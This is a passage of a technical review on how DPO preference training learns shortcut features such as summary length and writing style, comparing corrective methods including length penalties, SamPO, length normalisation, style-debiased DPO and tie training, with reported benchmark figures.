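The formula also holds within each type of document. Chosen summaries might be shorter than rejected ones for news and longer for medical records, with no difference overall. A language model can distinguish the types of document and learn a separate shortcut for each, whereas a log-linear model with one brevity feature would show no mean bias.

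Curci and colleagues tested the effect on general benchmarks, not on summarisation. They started with a preference dataset of answers from many models, ranked by a language model. They then regenerated all the answers with a larger and a smaller model from the same family, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. Training on the original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model, by 4.80 percentage points across four benchmarks of mathematics, truthfulness and instruction following. Training on the regenerated data lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several pairs of models.

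The two kinds of data also differ in how the better answer is chosen, so style may explain only part of the gap. But using more models to write the answers, still without a judge, narrowed the gap for most of the models tested, which suggests that the writing models' stylistic habits contribute to it. These runs all used a version of DPO that divides each log probability by the length of the text, so the figures may not apply to the standard DPO loss.

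### Where the approximation stops working

The linear approximation to σ is off by less than 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1, and by less than 0.12 for margins between −2 and 2. At a margin of 4 it gives 1.5, although σ cannot exceed 1. In the first invented dataset, neither feature predicts the label very well, so the typical margin is about 0.6, well within the range where the error is below 0.02.

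If nearly all the rejected summaries in clean synthetic pairs are longer than the chosen ones, brevity alone separates nearly all the pairs, and the margins soon grow beyond the range where the linear approximation is accurate. If every rejected summary is longer, the logistic loss has no minimum, and the weight on brevity can keep growing for as long as training continues. The formula would still return a finite number, so for such data it can show which features gain weight but not reliably how much.

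Simulations by Moya and colleagues give some idea of what survives outside the safe range. They used 10,000 pairs with five real and five shortcut features, and generated the pairs in three ways:

- When they drew the differences directly from a distribution with a nonzero mean, margins stayed below 1 and the shortcut weights approached the predicted values.
- When the labels depended on both kinds of feature, margins went well beyond 1 and the formula underestimated the shortcut weights. Multiplying all the weights by one common factor restored the agreement, so the formula had the proportions about right.
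- When the labels depended on the real features alone, margins also passed 1. The shortcut weights rose too far, drifted back down, and were still above the prediction when training ended.

One would expect the drift in the last case if fact-based labels eventually push the shortcut weights towards zero. The drift also suggests that a model can learn a shortcut early and lose it slowly, even when the labels are sound.

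Two of the theory's other assumptions fit summarisation badly. It assumes a log-linear model with fixed features, whereas a language model forms its own features during training and can combine them, as in the case of news and medical records. It also assumes that features that matter can be cleanly separated from those that do not. Brevity belongs partly to both groups, because writing less can itself improve faithfulness slightly but leaves out content.

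### A language model choosing hotels

To test an actual language model, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 invented comparisons between two hotels. Which hotel was better depended on factors such as price, distance and star rating. The descriptions also gave irrelevant details, such as the size of the lobby and the number of employees, which almost always favoured the better hotel in the training data.

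The model picked the better hotel in 92% of new comparisons of the same kind. Accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant details were unrelated to quality, and to 64% when they favoured the worse hotel. Since 64% is still above chance, the model had also learned something about price and distance. However, the shortcuts were in the question and the model only had to pick an option, so the experiment provides evidence about how DPO-trained models choose, but little about how they write.

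### SFT, DPO and KTO with planted shortcuts

The test closest to summarisation gives a less clear picture. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted shortcuts in training data for three tasks: answering questions about a passage, solving arithmetic problems and following instructions with formal constraints. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and KTO, which learns from unpaired texts marked as good or bad. They used each method to train Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, with the shortcut affecting either 10% or 90% of the examples, for a total of 162 trained models.

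The question-answering task resembles summarisation because a correct answer has to agree with a document. In two of the task's four versions, the chosen answers contained a date or a set word, such as "was", that the question did not call for. In the third, correct answers came only from the last 70% of the passage. In the fourth, every affected chosen answer was "no answer". GPT-4o mini judged whether the trained models' answers were correct. The table gives the accuracy with 10% and then with 90% of the data affected, averaged over the three model sizes.

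| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set word | 0.466 → 0.469 | 0.305 → 0.307 | 0.311 → 0.306 |
| Date | 0.399 → 0.423 | 0.311 → 0.302 | 0.304 → 0.317 |
| Late in the passage | 0.439 → 0.320 | 0.305 → 0.301 | 0.302 → 0.290 |
| "No answer" | 0.465 → 0.108 | 0.309 → 0.284 | 0.307 → 0.200 |

DPO barely changed. It was also stable in arithmetic, going from 0.787 to 0.779 when the training answers all fell between 1 and 5, and from 0.775 to 0.781 with a set word. Its largest drop across the nine datasets was 0.03, on an instruction-following task with a three-word vocabulary. In the other two instruction-following tasks, all three methods scored too low for the comparison to mean much.

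In document question answering, DPO's accuracy is lower than SFT's at 10%, but it hardly drops as the shortcut spreads, whereas SFT loses more than three quarters of its accuracy in the "no answer" version. These figures, from Shuieh and colleagues, don't support their conclusion that preference-based methods may be more vulnerable to surface cues in this task, where SFT scores higher.

Still, DPO's stable scores may only mean that the models learned little from this data. The 70-billion-parameter model scored between 0.333 and 0.349 in all eight of its DPO question-answering runs, whichever pattern the data contained. The SFT runs used a learning rate almost seven times as high and went through the data three times instead of once. Shuieh and colleagues report no scores for the untrained models, so it is unclear whether DPO changed their performance at all.

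Accuracy is also an indirect measure of a shortcut, because a model that has learned to put a date in every answer can still have its answers judged correct. The theory predicts a higher implicit reward for answers with dates, but the study did not measure implicit reward.

Comparing 10% with 90% may not test the theory sharply either. Suppose that only the chosen answer has a date in a share p of the pairs, and that neither answer has one in the rest. The mean difference and the mean squared difference are then both p. If dates are unrelated to the other features, the formula gives βθ = 2p/p = 2, whether p is 10% or 90%. The first update is nine times as large at 90%, so the amount of affected data matters in a short training run. But given enough training, a feature that differs in 10% of pairs can gain as much weight as one that differs in 90%, provided that the difference never runs in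 the opposite direction.

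## Length as a shortcut and the corrections for it

Length is easier for DPO to exploit than most shortcut features. Like the others, it can predict the label, but it also affects the loss directly because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens.

### How a sum over tokens rewards length

Token by token, the implicit reward of a summary y is

β Σ_t log [ π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

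where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the chosen summary has 30 tokens and the rejected one 50, and training lowers the log probability of every token in both by 0.1. The chosen summary loses 3 and the rejected one loses 5, so the difference is +2. With β = 0.1 the margin is 0.2 and the pair counts as correct. But the wrong number in the rejected summary lost no more than the correct words around it, so the model has learned nothing about the facts.

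The change still affects what the model writes. The probability of the shorter summary relative to the longer one is now about seven times what it was before training (e² ≈ 7.4). The lost probability has to go to other text, and the loss function doesn't specify which. Summaries get shorter if it goes to stopping early, and worse if it goes to unrelated words.

When the rejected summary is the shorter one, the same uniform drop gives −2 and the pair counts as wrong. The model can still reach +2 without learning any facts if every token gains 0.1. This is harder because the model has to predict the 50 tokens better, whereas it could make them less likely just by moving probability elsewhere. One way to predict them better is to imitate patterns in the longer chosen summaries, including their tendency to continue rather than stop.

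The model's texts can then grow by far more than the length gap in the training data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small model on the TL;DR summaries, where the chosen ones averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2, and another on dialogues with a similarly small gap. The DPO models wrote texts about twice as long on average.

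Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model separately on two sets of 27,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. The chosen answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. The model's average over five benchmarks rose from 49.7 before DPO to 51.0 with longer chosen answers, and fell to 40.6 with shorter ones. With shorter chosen answers, its score on a test of following formal instructions fell from 37.2 to 6.0.

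Synthetic pairs with padded rejected summaries look like the second, harmful set. Lu and colleagues attribute the collapse to DPO underestimating the reward of short chosen answers. The formula multiplies the average change per token by length, so this explanation holds only if tokens gain probability on average. If they lose it, as in the example above, a short chosen text gets an unearned advantage.

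### Why a shorter summary can look more faithful

If a model gets each claim wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a summary with ten claims is entirely correct 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and one with four claims 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A model that learns to write four claims instead of ten nearly doubles its score under the strict rule for faithfulness, but its individual claims are no more reliable, since 90% are correct in both cases.

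Real errors cluster, which makes the effect somewhat smaller. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), GPT-4o judged 11.2% of the original model's claims unsupported in hospital-stay summaries of about ten claims each. If those errors were independent, about 70% of the summaries would contain at least one, but 58.5% did.

A model can also raise its share of correct claims by writing shorter summaries that drop the claims it is most likely to get wrong. This is a real gain in faithfulness, but readers lose content. "Harwick will close a footbridge" is faithful to the newspaper item but leaves out the corrosion, the cost and the date. A developer who reports only faithfulness can't tell this model from one that got the corrosion right. Completeness, the share of the document's key facts that the summary covers, shows the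 difference.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found this problem in long-form question answering. Their model has no source document, so VeriScore splits each answer into claims and searches the web for support. They point out that a model can produce one correct fact more easily than 50 facts without an error, though both answers have perfect precision (the share of claims with support). More factual answers also tended to be shorter because they lacked the false statements, and training with DPO on this pattern made the model's answers much shorter.

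A reward for precision doesn't always have this effect. When Chen and colleagues switched from DPO to reinforcement learning and rewarded precision alone, the model gave 30.0 supported facts per answer, compared with 23.5 for the original model. Their formula may explain why. To avoid dividing by zero, they divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. This penalises very short answers, because an answer with a single correct claim scores 0.5, while one with 50 claims, all correct, scores 0.98.

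### What optimising one quality costs the others

Song and colleagues provide the clearest figures on this trade-off for summarisation. They had 13 models summarise the same documents, used a language model to score the summaries for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, and built preference pairs from the scores. They then trained Llama3-8b-instruct with DPO on one quality at a time, or on the average of all three. In the table, faithfulness is the share of faithful sentences, and conciseness is the share of sentences that contain a key fact. The last row uses pairs from SynFacEdit, the dataset of summaries with inserted errors.

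| Basis for the pairs | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Faithfulness alone | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 |
| Completeness alone | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 |
| Conciseness alone | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 |
| Average of all three | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |
| Synthetic edits | about 0.79 | 0.520 | 0.563 |

Training for conciseness alone cut completeness by 0.090 and raised faithfulness by only 0.013. This roughly matches the arithmetic above for a measure based on the share of correct statements. Training for faithfulness alone barely changed completeness, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Training on the average of all three qualities gave almost the same faithfulness with better completeness, which makes it the safer choice.

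The last row is more worrying, because DPO on synthetic edits apparently made the model less faithful and less complete, while conciseness rose. The faithfulness value is calculated from the other two scores and the average that Song and colleagues report. They suggest that the dataset was too small and too focused on clinical text. Size is not a convincing explanation, because 5,000 pairs from their own data, about as many as SynFacEdit has, raised all three scores (to 0.913, 0.606 and 0.587). The clinical focus may well have mattered, since the test documents ranged from news to meetings. A preference for shorter summaries would also lower completeness and raise conciseness, but it wouldn't by itself explain the drop in faithfulness. The experiment can't separate these causes because it changes both the subject matter and the source of the errors.

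### Adding a length term to the loss

Most corrections for length date from 2024, when researchers were mainly concerned with wordiness. People who compare chatbot answers tend to prefer longer ones, and models trained on their judgements become wordy. Synthetic pairs can instead teach a model to prefer brevity, and a correction for wordiness can make that preference worse.

Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward and repeat the derivation of DPO. The new loss is

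− E [ log σ( margin + α( |y_w| − |y_l| ) ) ]

where |y| is the length of a summary in tokens. With a positive α, a chosen summary that is longer than the rejected one starts with a bonus, so the model has less to gain from learning to prefer it. A shorter chosen summary starts with a handicap. In the example with 30 and 50 tokens, α = 0.05 adds −1 and turns 0.2 into −0.8. The factor that scales the pair's update, 1 − σ, rises from 0.45 to 0.69. The pair that teaches brevity therefore gets about 50% more influence.

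For padded rejected summaries, α should be negative. In the log-linear model from the previous section, if ordinary training would reward each extra token by c, training with the length term rewards it by c − α. Setting α = c therefore cancels the length shortcut exactly, without discarding any data. For example, if c = −0.05, a mild preference for brevity, setting α to −0.05 removes the preference, while setting it to 0.05 doubles it to −0.10.

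However, the developer may not be able to find that value. If every rejected summary is longer, c never settles on a value, so no fixed α cancels it. A single α also can't correct a dataset in which the chosen summaries are shorter for news and longer for medical records. The term corrects only length, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an explicit penalty function and may not suit other kinds of exploitation.

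The length term kept summaries and dialogue replies much closer in length to those of the fine-tuned starting model. On TL;DR, GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries slightly less often, though the difference was not statistically significant. At matched average lengths, the corrected models won close to 15% more comparisons than ordinary DPO. GPT-4 was judging overall quality and is known to be biased towards long texts, so these results provide little evidence about faithfulness.

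On dialogue, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first 10% of the first epoch, and its win rate peaked there. The corrected run improved throughout training. Park and colleagues suspect that the ordinary run quickly exploited length and never learned the harder features. Even the corrected models kept some length bias. Length and implicit reward were only weakly related on texts from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward on the models' own texts. A developer who checks for length bias only on the training pairs could miss it.

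### Sampling equal numbers of tokens

SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, leaves the data alone and changes the sum. It counts the tokens in both texts, takes the smaller number, T_m = min(|y_w|, |y_l|), and draws that many tokens at random from each text. The margin is then

β Σ_{t ∈ S_w} log [ π_θ(y_w,t) / π_ref(y_w,t) ] − β Σ_{t ∈ S_l} log [ π_θ(y_l,t) / π_ref(y_l,t) ]

where S_w and S_l are the two samples of T_m tokens, and each probability still depends on the document and the earlier tokens. In the example, SamPO uses all 30 tokens of the chosen summary and 30 of the 50 in the rejected one. If every token has lost 0.1, both sums are −3 and the margin is 0. A uniform drop no longer earns anything.

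The model's benchmark average was 49.7 before training. After training on the 27,000 pairs with shorter chosen answers, it fell to 40.6 with DPO but stayed at 49.7 with SamPO. Both methods used the same pairs, so most of the drop must have come from how DPO's loss adds up the tokens.

Sampling also discards part of the evidence about facts. If the only error in the 50-token summary is the word "four", the sample misses it 40% of the time, and the margin then leaves out the one token that makes the summary wrong. This happens more often as the padding gets longer.

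SamPO doesn't remove the correlation in the data either. A language model also predicts where a text ends, usually with a special end token. If chosen summaries always stop after one sentence, the model can raise the reward of that final token by making it more probable there. SamPO always includes this token when the chosen summary is the shorter one, so the model can still learn to write less.

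### Dividing by length

Length normalisation replaces each sum with an average per token:

β [ (1/|y_w|) log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − (1/|y_l|) log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ]

In the example, both averages are −0.1 and the margin is again 0. Unlike SamPO, this version, called LN-DPO, uses every token and involves no random sampling. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) reports that LN-DPO produces shorter answers and makes training more stable.

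Averages are much smaller than sums, so β has to be larger. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses β = 5. For two summaries of 40 tokens each, this is equivalent to 5/40 = 0.125 in ordinary DPO, close to the usual 0.1. Keeping the old β weakens the training signal. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalisation to its own variant of DPO significantly lowered scores on two chatbot benchmarks, and notes that normalisation effectively reduces β. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging, but multiplied the result by the mean length of the two texts to restore the scale. On the same 13-billion-parameter model, this version scored 52.4 across the five benchmarks, slightly below SamPO's 53.0.

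*Limite 1B* states that dividing by length removes the bias, but this removes only the part that comes from adding up token log probabilities, not the part that comes from the data. If training raises the log probability of stopping at the end of the 30-token chosen summary by 3 and changes nothing else, the average log probability per token rises by 0.1, and with β = 5 the margin is 0.5. The pair counts as correct because the model has learned to stop. Curci and colleagues also normalised by length, and their regenerated pairs still brought no benefit.

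Averaging also makes a single wrong word count for less in a longer summary. With β = 5, a drop of 3 in the log probability of "four" contributes 0.3 to the margin of a 50-token summary, but only 0.15 to that of a 100-token summary. In ordinary DPO, its contribution doesn't depend on length.

SimPO goes further and also drops the reference model. As *SteadyThought* (2026) sets it out, the expression inside σ is

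(β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ

where γ is a target that the difference between the two averages has to exceed. Without a reference model, a summary gets a high reward whenever its words are predictable on average, including when they were just as predictable before training.

### How the corrected losses compare

Lu and colleagues tested several of these methods on TL;DR summaries with the same 2.8-billion-parameter model. They used GPT-4 to compare each resulting model's summaries of 256 posts with those of the fine-tuned starting model.

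| Method | Share of wins | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.0% | 53.8 |
| Length term | 58.1% | 47.3 |
| SamPO | 65.7% | 69.5 |
| SimPO | 33.3% | 31.9 |

SamPO had the highest win rate in this group but also wrote the longest summaries, even though it is meant to reduce wordiness. Bias towards length in the judge may have raised its win rate. When the reference model was updated during training, SamPO matched DPO's 73.6% win rate with shorter summaries, averaging 49.5 tokens against DPO's 66.7. SimPO's summaries were so short that some lacked a subject or were ungrammatical. The test did not measure whether any of the summaries were faithful.

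Newer results also show problems with the 2024 methods. *BA-DPO* (2026) compares corrections on MultiPref, a set of human preferences between answers, using models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The length term removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but it overcorrected, so the models came to prefer the shorter answer. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's at both sizes, though at 8 billion parameters the difference was within the margin of error. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which trains models on synthetic pairs to answer questions, SamPO's outputs shrank to two words, although its score of 57.32 was higher than ordinary DPO's. SamPO can apparently lengthen outputs on one dataset and drastically shorten them on another.

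BA-DPO learns the size of its correction during training, so researchers don't have to guess a value such as α. At 8 billion parameters, its answers scored 6.1 with an automatic judge, compared with 6.5 for DPO. But the judge's scores followed answer length across all the methods, so it is unclear whether BA-DPO's lower score reflects worse answers or only shorter ones. An earlier proposal, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), reports answers 10% to 40% shorter and better performance. Shortening answers further is the wrong goal if the data already favour brevity.

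### Matching pairs by length

A developer can also remove the length difference from the data before training. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and chose the two that differed most in precision, on two conditions. Precision had to differ by more than 0.1, and the lengths l_c and l_r of the chosen and rejected answers had to satisfy

| 1 − l_c / l_r | ≤ 0.1

The footbridge pair from the first section would fail, because 16/29 is about 0.55 and the left side is 0.45. If no pair of answers met both conditions, Chen and colleagues dropped the question. They still kept about 3,700 pairs from some 4,000 questions, because ten answers can form 45 pairs. A recipe that makes only one rejected summary per document has no other pair to use, so it would lose every document whose rejected summary is too long.

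Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the most precise of ten answers to each question, with no limit on length. Averaged over six benchmarks, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. DPO on the length-matched pairs then raised precision to 67.8% and supported facts to 25.7. These gains are consistent with length matching working as intended, but the two stages used different training methods, and there was no DPO run without the length limit for comparison.

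Using matched pairs did not preserve the overall quality of the answers. GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original model's 51.0% of the time, and this fell to 37.8% after DPO. One possible cause is irrelevant material, which can vary between answers of the same length. When Chen and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to reward precision and the number of supported facts, the model added true but less relevant general statements, and its win rate dropped to 36.9%.

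A tolerance of 10% can also leave a shortcut. If every chosen summary is two words shorter than its rejected partner, brevity still predicts the label perfectly. Under the straight-line approximation from the previous section, and assuming length has no link to other features, the weight on each word settles at 2/δ, where δ is the constant difference in words. The weight is 0.15 for a difference of 13 words and 1 for a difference of two. The smaller difference takes longer to learn because the first update is proportional to δ, so a tolerance does help in a short training run. But developers should also make sure that the chosen summary is longer in about half of the pairs.

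Strict length matching can change which errors remain in the training data. Replacing "two" with "four" in a rejected summary doesn't change its length, but adding an unsupported sentence about a free shuttle bus makes it longer. A filter that discards pairs of unequal length will therefore remove many extrinsic errors, the most common kind in BART's XSum summaries. To keep these errors, a developer can add a supported sentence of similar length to the chosen summary, so that both summaries contain the same number of claims, with a false claim only in the rejected one.

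Paired summaries have to be matched on claims and length separately, as the study of hospital summaries shows. Its method, VERI-DPO, samples several summaries of the same records and uses a verifier model to label each claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by the evidence. It pairs two summaries only if one is clearly better supported and both contain a similar amount of checkable content. Further rules penalise repetition. It then trains with ordinary DPO.

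To test these controls, the researchers removed them and built new pairs from the same summaries. On average, the chosen summaries in these pairs had 1.56 fewer claims than the rejected ones but were only eight characters shorter, in a task where summaries run to nearly 2,000 characters, so a length filter would hardly have detected the difference. The table shows how models trained on each kind of pair did when GPT-4o judged their claims, averaged over three runs.

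| Pairs | Claims not supported | Supported claims per summary |
|---|---|---|
| With all controls | 7.4% | 13.1 |
| Without content and repetition controls | 8.6% | 12.4 |
| Random pairs | 10.2% | 11.6 |

The controls improved both measures, and repetition was about five times as high without them. The pairs without controls still beat random ones on both measures, so a preference for fewer claims did not ruin the training. The experiment removed several rules at once and changed the required gap between the two summaries, so the improvement can't be credited to matching the number of claims alone.

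The main VERI-DPO model became more faithful without writing shorter summaries. On 120 test prompts from 20 patients, its summaries grew from 1,855 to 2,159 characters, while the share of claims that GPT-4o judged unsupported fell from 11.6% to 6.4%. Two researchers in the field, who did not know which model had written which summary, preferred it to the original model for faithfulness in 56 of 100 comparisons and preferred the original in 18. For keeping important information, they preferred it in 47 and the original in 20. On records from 1,000 other patients, the number of claims stayed the same, but the share of unsupported claims fell much less, from 11.2% to 10.2%.

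## Style and fluency, and how equally factual pairs cancel them

Two summaries can match in length and number of claims but differ in style. One writer might open with the place and another with the date, or one might write "repairs" where the other writes "essential maintenance works". If one writer produced all the chosen summaries and the other all the rejected ones, a model can lower the DPO loss by learning to tell the writers apart.

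Style is easier to learn than factual accuracy because a writer's habits repeat. In the footbridge pair, the error is "four" instead of "two". Making "four" less likely doesn't help with the next pair, where the error may be a wrong surname. To get both right, the model has to compare each summary with its document. But a stock phrase recurs in thousands of rejected summaries, so an update that makes it less likely in one pair raises the margin in all of them.

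Inserting errors can also leave clumsy joins. A program that adds an unsupported phrase to a finished sentence might produce this:

> Engineers found corrosion in two supports with a free shuttle bus in March.

The model can lower the probability of such a sentence without looking at the article. This does little direct harm, since a fluent summariser hardly ever writes one. But the pair soon reaches a large margin and DPO gives it little further weight, so the model never has to learn that the article doesn't support the shuttle bus. If a language model wrote the rejected summaries and people wrote terse references, the rejected summaries are the more fluent ones, and the summariser can learn to write less smoothly.

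Most evidence that preference training strengthens style comes from tasks other than summarisation. *Style-Debiased DPO* cites *The Anatomy of Alignment*, by Ferrao and colleagues (2025), for the finding that preference tuning amplifies style features over content features. A translation experiment by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, provides similar evidence. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence, scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure, and trained a model with DPO on the best and worst of each set. They then tested it on new pairs, some with a clear winner and some with almost equal scores.

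With β = 0.1, the margins averaged 8.2 on the clear pairs and 0.7 on the near-equal ones, but the standard deviations were similar, at 12.0 and 13.2. So the model often had an overwhelming preference between two translations of the same measured quality. BLEURT misses some real differences, but such strong preferences suggest the model had also learned to favour particular wordings.

### Reversing the pairs that differ only in style

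*Style-Debiased DPO*, from September 2026, tries to remove the influence of style as a whole. It tests closed-book question answering, where a model answers from memory without seeing the text, rather than summarisation. The researchers first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic texts about 265 articles from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, to store the articles' content in the model. They then built 52,582 preference pairs, using a reference answer as the chosen text and the model's own answer as the rejected text.

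A judge model rated about two thirds of the rejected answers factually correct. For example, one question asks how a character called Charlie responds to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. The chosen answer picks option C, with some reasoning, in 76 words. The model's own answer also picks C, in 116 words. When the question was given without options, the model answered correctly in 253 words, under bracketed headings of its own. Ordinary DPO treats both of the model's answers as mistakes.

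Discarding the style-only pairs would protect the correct answers, but the remaining pairs would still teach the model to imitate the style of the chosen answers. The researchers instead keep the style-only pairs and train on them in reverse, with the model's own correct answer as the preferred one. They give these pairs a weight w that makes their effect on style cancel that of the remaining pairs.

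To find w, let p be the share of pairs with a real factual difference, and suppose that every pair pushes the model towards the chosen style by the same amount s. The factual pairs contribute ps in total and the reversed pairs contribute −w(1 − p)s. These add up to zero when

w = p / (1 − p)

With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, p is 0.4 and w is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If each factual pair also adds one unit of push towards the facts, the totals are as follows.

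| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Push towards facts | Push towards the chosen style |
|---|---|---|
| Train as usual | 2 | 5 |
| Discard | 2 | 2 |
| Reverse with weight 2/3 | 2 | 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 |

The cancellation is exact only for the first update, and it removes mean bias but not leakage. The researchers therefore limit how far training moves the model from its starting point.

Every chosen answer ends with the special end token, and reversing most of the pairs made that token less likely. In early runs, the model could no longer stop and repeated one sentence up to the length limit. The researchers therefore left the end token out of the sums that define the margin. They also added a penalty that applies whenever a correct rejected answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

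### Results in closed-book question answering

The test on QuALITY has 4,609 questions with four options each. Each score in the table comes from the best checkpoint of a single run.

| Preference training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.21% |
| DPO, original settings | 52.77% |
| DPO, tuned learning rate | 56.53% |
| DPO, tuned, correct rejected answers discarded | 56.79% |
| SamPO | 57.32% |
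| Style-debiased DPO | 59.17% |

Part of the drop with the original settings came from answers in an unusable format. Tuning removed the drop but brought no clear gain. SamPO, which equalises the number of tokens in the two sums, recovered about a point, so length explains some of DPO's failure.

The advantage over SamPO is less certain than it looks in the table. Style-debiased DPO averaged 58.55% over three random seeds, 1.23 points above SamPO, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The researchers ran SamPO only once. The gain also depends on stopping early. The best checkpoint came halfway through the data. By the end, the three runs averaged 56.83%, and one had fallen to 55.79%, below the starting model.

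To isolate the effect of reversal, the researchers trained only on the factual pairs, which lowered accuracy from 59.17% to 55.82%. But this run used twice the learning rate. At that rate the full method scored 56.61%, only 0.79 points higher. The run without reversal also had only a third of the data, so neither comparison is quite fair.

The second benchmark, AToKE, gives a stronger result. It tests facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for in a given year. The researchers taught three models the old and new facts in 8,819 cases, then asked for each fact. The score is the share of correct answers.

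| Model | Rejected answers that were wrong | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73.4% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

Ordinary DPO did the most damage where the fewest rejected answers were wrong, as one would expect if penalising correct answers causes the damage. The AToKE results come from one seed. gpt-5-mini both sorted the training pairs and marked the final answers, and no human checked either.

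Whether cancelling style produced the gains is less clear. Reversal makes the model's own correct answers more likely, while the factual pairs make its wrong answers less likely. Together, these effects could improve accuracy even if style had no influence. Varying w could help separate the two explanations. If cancellation matters, accuracy should peak when w is near p/(1 − p).

The length of the answers also suggests that style did not fully cancel. On QuALITY, the model averaged 28 words per answer before preference training, 15 after ordinary DPO at the lower learning rate, and 200 at the best checkpoint of style-debiased DPO. By the end of training the average was 382 words, and 14% of the answers reached the length limit, mostly by repeating a sentence. The longer answers often recalled the story before choosing an option, which may itself have helped. Gemma is the clearest evidence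 that length is not the whole explanation, since its answers on AToKE averaged 10 words both before and after training, yet it gained the most.

### When the pairs don't share one style

The derivation of w assumes the same style difference in every pair. Suppose instead that the difference is s_F in the factual pairs and s_S in the style-only ones. The total push on style is then

p s_F − w(1 − p) s_S = p (s_F − s_S)

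so whatever the two groups do not have in common remains. *Style-Debiased DPO* examines one way this could happen. Its data mix multiple-choice and free-text answers, which differ in style, and a different mix in each group would leave something over. The mixes turned out to be nearly identical, and the researchers put the remainder below 0.5% of one group's push.

The lengths match less closely. For multiple choice, the chosen answers averaged 61 words, while the rejected ones averaged 146 when wrong and 134 when correct. If the chosen answers were equally long in both groups, the differences were 85 and 73 words, so about 14% of the length difference in the factual pairs would remain after the equally factual pairs cancelled the rest. For free text, the figure is about 9%. Both remainders favour shorter answers, so they can't explain why the trained model wrote longer ones. The missing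 end token and drift after the first update are more likely causes.

The assumption will often fail badly in summarisation, because inserting an error also changes the style. Suppose a language model tries to insert errors into many summaries but sometimes leaves them faithful. If the successful attempts add 13 words on average and the failed ones add five, reversing the failed attempts with weight p/(1 − p) would cancel only five of the 13 words.

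A developer could multiply w by 13/5 to cancel length exactly. But if both groups contain the same number of extra adjectives, the larger weight would overcorrect for adjectives and teach the model to prefer them. A single weight can cancel two features only if both differ between the groups in the same proportion.

### How much depends on the judge

The researchers use a judge model to choose which pairs to reverse, and the result depends on the scoring method. They compared two methods on the multiple-choice pairs. When the judge had only the question and the two answers, it rated about 11% of the rejected answers as wrong. When it also had the article, and scores were discounted for answers that used little of the article's wording, the share rose to about 33%. The corresponding values of w are 0.12 and 0.49.

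The discount mixes style into a score meant to measure facts. It counts how many of an answer's words fall in runs of three or more words from the article, so a correct answer in different wording can end up among the wrong ones. The prompt also has the judge check whether the answer uses the source's key terms. For summaries, such a score would favour copying over faithful paraphrase.

Missed errors are especially harmful. In the example with five pairs, suppose the judge overlooks one of the two factual errors. It then counts one factual pair and four style-only pairs, so w = 1/4. Style still cancels, but the overlooked pair now pushes the model towards the error, and the total push towards facts falls from 2 to 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the judge instead flags one correct answer as wrong, w rises to 3/2 and the push towards facts stays at 2. Developers using this method should therefore prefer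 a strict judge, particularly for subtle errors in fluent summaries.

### Tie training

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, a remedy that does not assume a shared style. They add pairs in which both texts are equally good but differ in shortcut features, and randomly choose which text to mark as better. The loss stays the same.

An equal pair for the footbridge article could contain the 16-word chosen summary from the first section and this version with 28 words:

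> The Mill Lane footbridge in Harwick is going to close so that repairs can take place, following the discovery by engineers of corrosion in two of the supports.

Both make the same claims, and both are true to the article.

Random labels penalise any strong preference. Suppose the model favours the shorter summary by a margin of 2. Its loss is 0.13 if the label matches that preference and 2.13 if it does not, an average of 1.13. A model with no preference has a loss of 0.69, so the model does best on such pairs by having none. Since the two summaries agree on the facts, it can lose its preference only by reducing the weight on the features that differ.

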